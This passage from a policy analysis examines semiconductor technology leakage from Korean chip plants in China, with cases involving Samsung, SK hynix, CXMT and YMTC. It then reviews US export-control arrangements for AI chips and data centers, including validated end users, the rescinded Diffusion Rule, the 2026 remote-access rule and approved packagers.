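In December 2025, prosecutors announced charges against ten people, including Jeon, over the leak, according to Reuters' *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* (2025). Most of the other defendants say they did not know the recipe was stolen. They argue that CXMT's engineers developed the process by pooling what they remembered from Samsung. Park, the subject of an Interpol red notice, is hiding in China.

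On either account, the knowledge came from people who had learned Samsung's DRAM process. Samsung makes its DRAM in South Korea, while Xi'an makes NAND, so this leak did not require the Chinese plant. CXMT did not need the plant to recruit Samsung engineers either, because it offered them at least twice their previous salaries after tax. Prosecutors say three members of CXMT's second development team received between 1.5 billion and 3 billion won each over four to six years.

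### A leak that began in China

One conviction did involve an employee in China. In August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former employee of SK hynix's Chinese subsidiary, according to Asia Business Daily's *Former SK hynix Employee Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months*. The charges included breach of trust and violations of trade-secret and technology-protection laws. Evertiq's *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information to Chinese* (2026) reports that the employee downloaded confidential documents from the company's internal server and printed or photographed them.

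The documents concerned image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in cameras. The employee leaked the information while looking for work at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, according to *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026). The court treated the employee's confession and the recovery of most of the secrets as mitigating factors, Edaily reports.

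Here the company's presence in China did matter, but the technology was unrelated to the memory made at Wuxi and Dalian. The employee needed access to the company network, which a sales office can provide as easily as a fab. SK hynix could reduce this risk by limiting which files its staff in China can open, without changing the machines in its plants.

Suppliers can also leak a chipmaker's secrets. In June 2025 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a vice president of an SK hynix supplier in a case about cleaning recipes and other process technology. Asia Business Daily reports that the supplier was also fined 1 billion won. Suppliers often learn parts of a customer's process to serve it, and they can do so in South Korea or China.

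### What the lack of cases from the plants means

None of these convictions involves a process taken from a production line at one of the four plants. How reassuring this is depends on whether such a theft would have been discovered.

A leak from the plants might well have stayed hidden. A Chinese engineer who leaves Xi'an for YMTC with ten years of experience has probably broken no law. If the engineer also took documents, Korean prosecutors would have trouble reaching someone who never leaves China, since they have not managed to bring back even Park, a Korean suspect they have identified.

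Suppose an official starts out thinking that the plants are equally likely to leak a lot or hardly at all. If they leak a lot, the official expects a 30 percent chance that a public case would have appeared by now. If they hardly leak, the chance is 5 percent. Seeing no case then changes the probability of serious leakage from 50 percent to:

0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95) = 0.42

The official should be only slightly less worried. If prosecutors would have exposed serious leakage 90 percent of the time, the same lack of cases would reduce its probability to about 10 percent. These detection rates are invented, but the true rate for local staff in China is probably closer to the first.

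The thefts in Korea are weak evidence that the plants in China leak capability. Chinese firms can get very valuable information without a foreign fab nearby, so closing the plants would not stop this kind of theft. The thefts also don't show how much local engineers learn in Xi'an or Wuxi.

### How CXMT and YMTC advanced

CXMT began mass-producing 18nm DRAM in 2023, becoming the first Chinese company and the fourth in the world to do so. Its share of the global DRAM market has reached about 5 percent, according to 유 (2026), in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야*. Prosecutors estimate that the theft cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone. They also say it made it easier to develop Chinese HBM, although HBM requires stacking methods as well as good DRAM.

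TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) reports court testimony that the stolen technology let CXMT skip years of research. That is plausible, but the recipe was clearly not enough by itself. CXMT began mass production about seven years after Park copied the notes and five years after it ordered the machines. During that time, its engineers had to make hundreds of manufacturing steps work together on their own equipment.

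CXMT also had large amounts of state money and could buy American, Japanese and Dutch machines on ordinary commercial terms for most of that period. It licensed DRAM patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German chipmaker, and did its own development work. It is very difficult to estimate the damage from the theft because these other factors also helped CXMT.

Of the four allied-owned plants, only SK hynix's in Wuxi makes DRAM, so it would be the most obvious local source of knowledge for CXMT. None of the published cases traces any part of CXMT's process to Wuxi. CXMT may still have hired people who trained there.

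YMTC is a better test of leakage from the Xi'an plant because both make NAND. In late 2022 the research firm TechInsights took apart a consumer drive and found a 232-layer YMTC chip. The Xi'an plant was then making 128-layer chips, so YMTC could not have copied a 232-layer process from the production lines there. It could still have hired engineers from the plant who knew how to keep etching machines stable or increase the share of working chips, since those skills remain useful from one generation to the next.

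YMTC's progress also has other explanations. It has had state backing, and until October 2022 it could buy American machines directly. Since then, it has still had help from Japanese and Chinese toolmakers. Its own research has produced technology that its Korean competitors reportedly want to use.

### Korean trials of Chinese machines

US limits could increase leakage by giving the Korean companies a reason to work with Chinese toolmakers. Samsung and SK hynix have spent about two years evaluating etching machines from AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, for their plants in China, according to a Reuters report carried in August 2026 by the Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews. Neither company has started using the machines widely in production.

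Before adopting an etcher, a fab runs test wafers through it, measures the etched holes and tells the toolmaker what went wrong. The toolmaker changes the machine and the fab tests it again, a cycle that often lasts many months. By the end, the toolmaker has a better machine and can tell other customers that Samsung or SK hynix has approved it. Both companies are testing AMEC's etchers for their Chinese plants, and would probably have much less reason to do so without those plants.

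The companies worry that Washington will restrict repairs and spare parts for the Western machines they already have, and the MATCH Act has made that possibility more concrete. The lower price of Chinese machines is another attraction. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights says they cost 20 to 30 percent less than comparable ones from major foreign suppliers.

But the trials began around the summer of 2024, when the Xi'an and Wuxi plants still had open-ended permission to import American etchers, so the switch to annual licenses cannot have caused them. The companies may have expected trouble because the 2022 waivers were short, or they may have wanted cheaper machines. Annual licenses do give them a stronger reason to finish the trials and start buying the machines.

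The Korean plants would not be very large customers. Their combined investment in 2025 was 1,487 billion won, or about $1 billion:

465.4 (Xi'an) + 440.6 (Dalian) + 581.0 (Wuxi) = 1,487.0 billion won

Deutsche Bank values China's market for wafer-processing equipment at $28 billion in 2026. Even if the Korean plants had spent their entire investment on Chinese machines, they would have accounted for less than 4 percent of a market that size. The bank already expects four Chinese toolmakers, including AMEC, to take 25 to 30 percent of the market that year, or almost 40 percent excluding lithography.

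AMEC already supplies YMTC, so it can test its machines in an advanced NAND plant. Korean orders would mainly give it a reputation outside China and experience with another company's process. Both could help if it later tries to sell to plants in other countries, where American toolmakers have so far faced little Chinese competition. For now, the long approval process, concerns about intellectual property and pressure from Washington may keep the Korean orders small.

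### Bonding technology from YMTC

Some technology is also moving from China to Korea. Samsung and SK hynix have reportedly made deals to license YMTC patents on wafer bonding, in which a manufacturer makes a chip's memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, then joins the two wafers face to face. Making the parts separately lets engineers use the best conditions for each and keeps the heat needed for the memory cells from damaging the control circuits.

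China may restrict these deals. *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, December 7, 2026) describes a draft Chinese rule that would require a license to export bonding technology for 3D NAND. The draft lists the technology under AI chip design and also covers DRAM, but it excludes finished chips and solid-state drives. YMTC could therefore keep selling its products abroad, but it would need Beijing's approval to export the bonding technology used to make them.

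If YMTC's Korean competitors find its patents worth licensing, it must have done important work that it did not copy from their plants in China. The deals are weaker evidence about the rest of its process, because a company can be ahead in bonding and still benefit from hiring someone who knows how Samsung etches deep holes. A patent license also permits the use of an invention without necessarily providing the practical knowledge needed to make it work.

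The final rule could affect the Korean plants. If it covers all bonding technology developed in China, whoever owns it, Samsung might need a Chinese license to send bonding research results from Xi'an to Korea. That would give Samsung a reason to do this research in Korea instead. Beijing would also gain some leverage over companies that already depend on annual licenses from Washington.

### The arguments on each side

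The plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian could leak capability even if nobody steals documents, because they train local engineers on advanced machines and those engineers can move to Chinese companies that make the same kinds of chips. CXMT's history shows how much a few experienced people can help a company that already has money and machines. Moves within China would also be much harder to detect than the recruitment of Koreans, since nobody has to emigrate.

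The past record may understate this risk. When the Xi'an plant was making 128-layer chips, YMTC could learn little from it about higher layer counts. The plant now makes 236-layer chips and is moving to 286, so its engineers are learning things that would be more useful to a Chinese competitor. Each upgrade also leaves used machines that the owner has to keep from reaching Chinese firms.

However, the plants also compete with Chinese firms for workers and customers. If Samsung closed Xi'an, thousands of trained employees would be looking for jobs at once, and YMTC could hire many of them. Chinese buyers would also need another source of NAND. The plants give American toolmakers a market in China that might otherwise shrink further. Applied Materials had $8.53 billion in sales in China in fiscal 2025, 30 percent of its total.

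How much the plants hold back Chinese rivals depends on whether chips are in short supply. During a shortage, YMTC can sell everything it makes whether or not the Korean plant in Xi'an is running, so the plant takes few sales from it. When supply exceeds demand, as TrendForce expects in 2027, the plant is more likely to take sales from YMTC. Over several years, Korean competition could also leave YMTC with less profit to spend on new plants.

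These arguments support treating existing lines and upgrades differently. Shutting down a line would probably send more trained workers to Chinese firms than keeping it running, and the knowledge used on older lines is less valuable to those firms. An upgrade brings in newer knowledge, so the risk of leakage rises while the benefit of keeping the current workforce employed stays much the same.

### Data that would decide it

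The most useful missing information is where the plants' engineers go when they leave. Samsung and SK hynix could count how many join Chinese chipmakers each year and compare that rate with the rate at their Korean sites. If five of every 1,000 engineers in Xi'an left for Chinese chipmakers each year, compared with one in 1,000 in Korea, the plant's location would look important. The companies would also need to report what those engineers had worked on, because losing a specialist in deep etching matters more than losing someone who maintained the water supply.

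Technical evidence could show whether those moves helped the new employers. A firm such as TechInsights could compare YMTC's chips from before and after Xi'an switched to 236 layers, looking for features otherwise found only in Samsung's chips. A close match would not prove a leak from Xi'an, since Samsung uses the same process in Korea, but it would show investigators where to look. Information on YMTC's yields would be even more useful, though YMTC is unlikely to provide it.

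Officials also need a record of every machine the plants replace, with its serial number and destination. When a plant tests Chinese equipment, they would want to know what results it gave the toolmaker, since a few detailed reports might help a toolmaker such as AMEC more than a large order. BIS could ask for much of this when it renews the annual licenses, although Chinese data laws might limit what the companies can share about individual employees.

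Researchers could measure how much the plants displace Chinese rivals by tracking where customers buy when the Xi'an or Dalian plant cuts production. If most of the lost orders go to YMTC, restricting the plants would strengthen it. If they go to Samsung's Korean plants or to Micron, the restrictions would help YMTC less.

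## Carrying these arrangements over to AI chips and data centers

BIS faces some of the same questions with AI chips as with the machines in Xi'an and Wuxi: who may receive them, who owns the recipient, and what happens after delivery. It first tried to answer them by reusing the VEU program, opening VEU status to data centers outside China on October 2, 2024, while the Korean plants still had their open-ended permission.

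### Validated status for data centers

The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centers apply for validated end user (VEU) status from any country where advanced AI chips need a US license, except countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It renamed the existing program for China and India "General VEU" and sent data center and General VEU applications to the same committee. An approved data center could receive accelerators and most other controlled goods it needed to operate, but not military items. BIS expected ten applications.

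The conditions went well beyond those for fabs, mainly because a data center sells the use of its chips. Samsung's customers buy memory, while Samsung keeps control of the etching machines. A cloud company's customer can use thousands of accelerators from another country, so BIS wanted to know about the customers as well as the applicant.

| | Fab (General VEU) | Data center VEU, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
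| Customers | No list required | Current and potential customers in the application, current ones in each report |
| Reports to BIS | From reexporters, once a year | From reexporters and the data center, twice a year |
| Content of the site's own reports | None required | Chips in stock, dates received, how customers use them |
| Host government | Committee considers its export controls | It must also give assurances about safe and secure use |
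| Place of use | The company's own site or one it effectively controls | The company's own approved site only |

Applicants also had to describe their physical security, staff access, cybersecurity, network and suppliers, and explain how much computing power each intended use required. BIS could then set conditions to suit the site. The examples it gave included admitting US inspectors, barring anyone working for a company on the Entity List, and refusing to supply computing power above set thresholds to "entities or countries of concern".

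With an inventory and a customer list every six months, inspectors would know far more before a visit than they did at the fabs. But the operator would write both documents and might not know who really owned a customer.

### The Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025 BIS made the new status part of a much larger licensing system, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licenses for advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions. Companies based in the United States or certain close allies could become "universal" VEUs and build data centers in many countries under one approval. Other companies could become "national" VEUs, approved for one country at a time, if their government had an arrangement with the US government.

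The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* limited where universal VEUs could put their AI computing power. An American company had to keep at least half of it in the United States. A company from one of the close allies could put no more than 25 percent outside that group of countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. It would have needed at least four such countries to use its full 25 percent.

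The security conditions were far more detailed than anything BIS had asked of a fab. An outside assessor had to certify each data center every year. Server rooms could have no windows, and each site needed either a roving guard or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Companies also had to plan for attempts to seize their chips. Twice a year they had to count the chips at each facility and account for any they had lost, moved or resold, and any that had failed.

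BIS also asked applicants for national status how they would verify that chips had not left the approved country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* suggests using "the ping times to nearby secure servers". A ping time is the delay between sending a signal to a computer and receiving its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, a short delay puts a limit on the distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can be no farther away than:

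300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Mainland China is farther than that, so the chip is not there. The test cannot tell Singapore from neighboring Malaysia, and a slow reply proves little because ordinary network congestion also causes delays. Officials would also need to confirm that the right chip had replied, for example by checking that it held a secret key that nobody could copy to another machine. Even a perfect location check would not identify the person using the chip.

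On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS promised a replacement, but Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned one. BIS formally rescinded the rule that November. The data center VEU came from the separate 2024 rule, so it may survive in its original form.

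There appears to be no public record of a data center receiving VEU status. The VEU list that BIS reprinted in October 2024 contained only General VEUs, as expected on the data center program's first day. A missing entry would not prove that BIS never approved a data center, since TSMC's VEU status did not appear in the Federal Register.

### Named buyers in the UAE and a sales cap for China

BIS has since approved data center companies by name outside the VEU program. Its July 2026 rule for the United Arab Emirates, described in Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), lets listed recipients obtain advanced AI chips without individual licenses. The list covers UAE government agencies, local subsidiaries of certain American cloud companies and two Emirati AI companies. The final recipient and every end user must be on the list.

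The two Emirati companies will lose their approval on April 6, 2027, unless they "become US companies" by then or BIS decides otherwise. The rule does not define that phrase, as Morgan Lewis points out. It could mean moving a headquarters, selling a majority of the shares or registering an American parent, which would give Washington very different amounts of control. The deadline resembles the expiry of an annual license, except that it also puts pressure on the companies to change their nationality.

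For China itself, BIS set a quantity limit. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows license applications for some accelerators, in the class of Nvidia's H200, if total shipments of a product to China and Macau are no more than half the number shipped to US customers. Buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. The cap depends on American demand. If US customers bought a million units of a chip, Chinese customers could buy up to 500,000, but the allowance would stop growing once US customers moved to a newer model.

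### A Chinese parent outside China

The headquarters test eases controls on a fab in China when its parent is in a friendly country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the same idea in reverse to AI chips. On May 31, 2026, it confirmed that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, even if the buyer is located elsewhere. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates this requirement to November 17, 2023. A June follow-up confirmed that the requirement also covers servers containing the chips.

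Officials disagreed over whether the guidance restated an existing rule or closed a gap. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the guidance came out on a Sunday, two days after an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. The article cites a Bloomberg report that officials spent that week arguing over whether their policy had let Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses.

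BIS is right that the requirement was old. Its October 2024 rule on data centers had already mentioned worldwide license requirements for companies with Chinese parents. The doubt arose because the Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a new paragraph, and in May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. A company could reasonably wonder whether the old requirement still applied.

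BIS's reading makes more sense as policy. The requirement for less powerful chips had not changed, so under the other reading a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore would have needed a license for weaker chips but not for stronger ones. However, BIS took just over a year to settle the question publicly. (Tech Times puts the gap at 18 months, which does not match the dates it gives.) Any chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought in that time are already in their data centers, and the guidance lets "bona fide" operators keep using and servicing their chips until further notice.

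### Renting chips from abroad

The guidance covered chips that a Chinese-owned company buys, but the company could still rent chips from someone else. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS announced a rule on remote access on November 15, 2026. The government made the text public the next day, and it took effect on November 19. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.)

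The rule controls remote use by restricting chip shipments. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if it knows the data center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, an accelerator from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

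Data centers that share work over a network count together. A data center also needs a license if it takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips arrive. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

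A Chinese company might still rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well enough for running finished models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also introduced a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the supplier files reports. The table shows the combined effect on chips for a data center in Malaysia.

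| Owner and customers | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | License needed, according to BIS | License needed |
| Malaysian or Korean company, no Chinese customers | No license needed in practice | License needed |
| American company, no Chinese customers | No license needed in practice | No license needed, but the supplier reports the shipment |
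| American company renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | No license needed in practice | License needed |

Being a Korean company helps Samsung more in Xi'an than it would in Malaysia. For fabs in China, BIS favors owners from a long list of friendly countries, but the exemption for AI chips in five countries, including Malaysia, covers only American owners.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deployments for Chinese customers contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to want that legal question settled.

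### Approved packagers as trusted intermediaries

The November rule also narrowed a fast track for the companies that make AI chips. A foundry that makes a chip for an outside designer may not know what the chip is for, so a Chinese company could order AI chips through a front company that claimed to make something else. In January 2025, BIS therefore told foundries and packagers, which cut finished wafers into chips and mount them for use, to presume that certain advanced logic chips were data-center chips needing a license.

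A supplier could overcome the presumption in three ways, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*:

- BIS had approved or provisionally authorized the chip's designer;
- the foundry had checked the chip itself;
- a packager on BIS's approved list had packaged the chip and confirmed that it had fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion.

The third route relied on trusted intermediaries. BIS vetted 24 packagers, including Samsung and five other Korean companies, so that it did not have to vet every small designer. This is sensible because a packager handles the physical chip and could lose a large business if it lied. VEU status relied on Samsung in a similar way, although Samsung used the machines itself, whereas a packager only passes the chip on.

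A packager can check chips honestly and still miss an evasion scheme. A front company could split a design with 60 billion transistors into three chips of 20 billion, each of which would pass the check, and connect them later on a circuit board. The packager has no particular ability to find out who owns the designer or what happens to the chips after they leave. BIS was reportedly worried about this kind of scheme, with Chinese money behind shell companies in Southeast Asia.

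Designers can no longer use the foundry or packager routes if they or their ultimate parents are in China, Russia or other countries of concern, or in any of the five countries that the rule added. Their only remaining route is designer approval. Provisional status carries quarterly reporting duties and, for anyone who applies after December 31, 2026, will last only 180 days from the application. The packagers stay on the list and can still vouch for chips from designers elsewhere. BIS thus still trusts the intermediaries, but no longer relies on them when the main doubt is who owns the designer.

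### Fab machines and AI chips compared

| | Fab machine | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Hundreds in a large plant | Hundreds of thousands in the largest data centers |
| Mobility | Weighs tonnes and needs gas lines, a cleanroom and specialists to reinstall it | One person can carry several, and they work in any suitable server |
| Dependence on servicing | Needs regular parts and skilled engineers | Few parts wear out, and the operator replaces failed chips |
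| Ease of counting | Inspectors can see every machine | Inspectors have to sample, or trust software |
| Remote use | Very little | Nearly all of the chip's value |

The United States and the UAE plan a data center in Abu Dhabi that will draw 1 gigawatt. If each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site would hold 500,000. Nobody could inspect each one, but sampling works better here than in a fab. Suppose 1,000 of the 500,000 chips are missing, enough to exceed the November threshold if they are H100s. Inspectors who check 1,500 at random have this chance of finding at least one gap:

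1 − 0.998^1,500 ≈ 0.95

Inspectors looking for a large diversion of AI chips would have to check only 0.3 percent of the chips, whereas inspectors looking for two missing machines among 200 would have to check 155. Two missing accelerators would matter to almost nobody, although two missing etchers could matter to a Chinese toolmaker. A diversion of chips has to be large to be worth worrying about, and large diversions are easier to detect. The chip inspectors would need a reliable list of serial numbers, and someone would have to open servers to read the numbers.

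Remote use is the harder problem, because a Chinese company could use every chip in a data center without any of them leaving their approved location. The nearest equivalent at a fab is a Chinese chip designer ordering from TSMC's Nanjing plant, but TSMC then has to make and ship physical chips, which officials can count.

### Which features would work for AI chips

BIS has already written versions of most of the fab arrangements into its rules for AI chips.

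| Feature of the fab controls | Nearest legal text on AI chips | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Named recipients | Data center VEU, the UAE list, approved packagers and designers | Customers matter as much as the recipient |
| Ownership tests | The 2023 rule on Chinese parents, the exemption for American parents | A Chinese parent counts against a site outside China |
| Yearly quantities | Geographic caps in the Diffusion Rule (rescinded), the cap on H200-class sales to China | Neither limits one site for one year |
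| Control through servicing | General Prohibition 10, which covers illegally exported chips | No general restriction on servicing, and the May 2026 guidance lets it continue |
| Protection for existing sites | The May 2026 guidance, the 90-day period in the November rule | Temporary |

These texts show what BIS has been willing to write, but they are too recent, or BIS enforced them too little, for us to know how well they work. The judgments below are inferences from the differences between machines and chips.

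Naming recipients should work well because a few large companies build most of the biggest data centers, and they have reputations to protect and constantly need new chips. BIS should name the site as well as the company, as it does for fabs, because chips are easy to move. It could also require location checks, which are more useful for chips than for heavy equipment such as etching machines. But a list of approved data centers would still depend on how well the operators screen their customers.

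Ownership tests are necessary for AI chips but easier to evade than for fabs. Samsung and SK hynix are long-established companies with well-known headquarters. A company that buys or rents AI chips may be a few months old, with its owners hidden behind several other companies. The Diffusion Rule required VEUs to report Chinese stakes, exempting only holdings below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, in companies listed on an allied stock exchange. That is a better model for AI chips than a test based on where a company is headquartered. However, BIS has been cautious about extending controls through ownership. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended, for at least a year, a separate rule covering affiliates of certain companies on US restricted-party lists.

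Yearly quantity limits would suit a data center better than a fab. A fab has to forecast its use of thousands of kinds of parts, while a data center mostly needs large numbers of the same few chips and can hold a small reserve of identical spares. BIS would do best to set the limit in total processing performance (TPP) rather than number of chips, because a limit of 10,000 chips would allow in twice as much computing power once the next model is twice as fast. Yearly renewal would give BIS leverage over a data center that is still growing, but less over one that is full, because installed chips keep working after the license expires.

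For the same reason, control through servicing would be weak. If 5 percent of a data center's chips failed each year and the operator could not replace them, about 86 percent (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) would still work after three years. By then, newer chips would probably have overtaken them anyway. Chipmakers could design chips that stop working without periodic authorization from the manufacturer, but that would be a new technical control, not a version of the servicing rules. Buyers would also worry that the US government could switch off a data center they had paid for.

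Letting a foreign company rent AI chips from a trusted operator preserves more control over how it uses them than selling it the chips. A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, while a fab that loses its service engineers may keep running for months or years. A customer that was cut off would still keep any model it had already trained.

Existing data centers have a weaker claim to protection than existing fabs. SK hynix can use its Wuxi plant only to make chips, and the plant would decline without American parts. A data center in Malaysia that loses a Chinese tenant can immediately offer the same chips to someone else, though perhaps at a lower price. It therefore makes sense to let operators keep chips they bought in good faith while requiring a license for the customers, which is roughly what BIS did in November. A permanent exemption like the MATCH Act's for existing fabs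 would reward companies that hurried to fill a data center before the rules changed.
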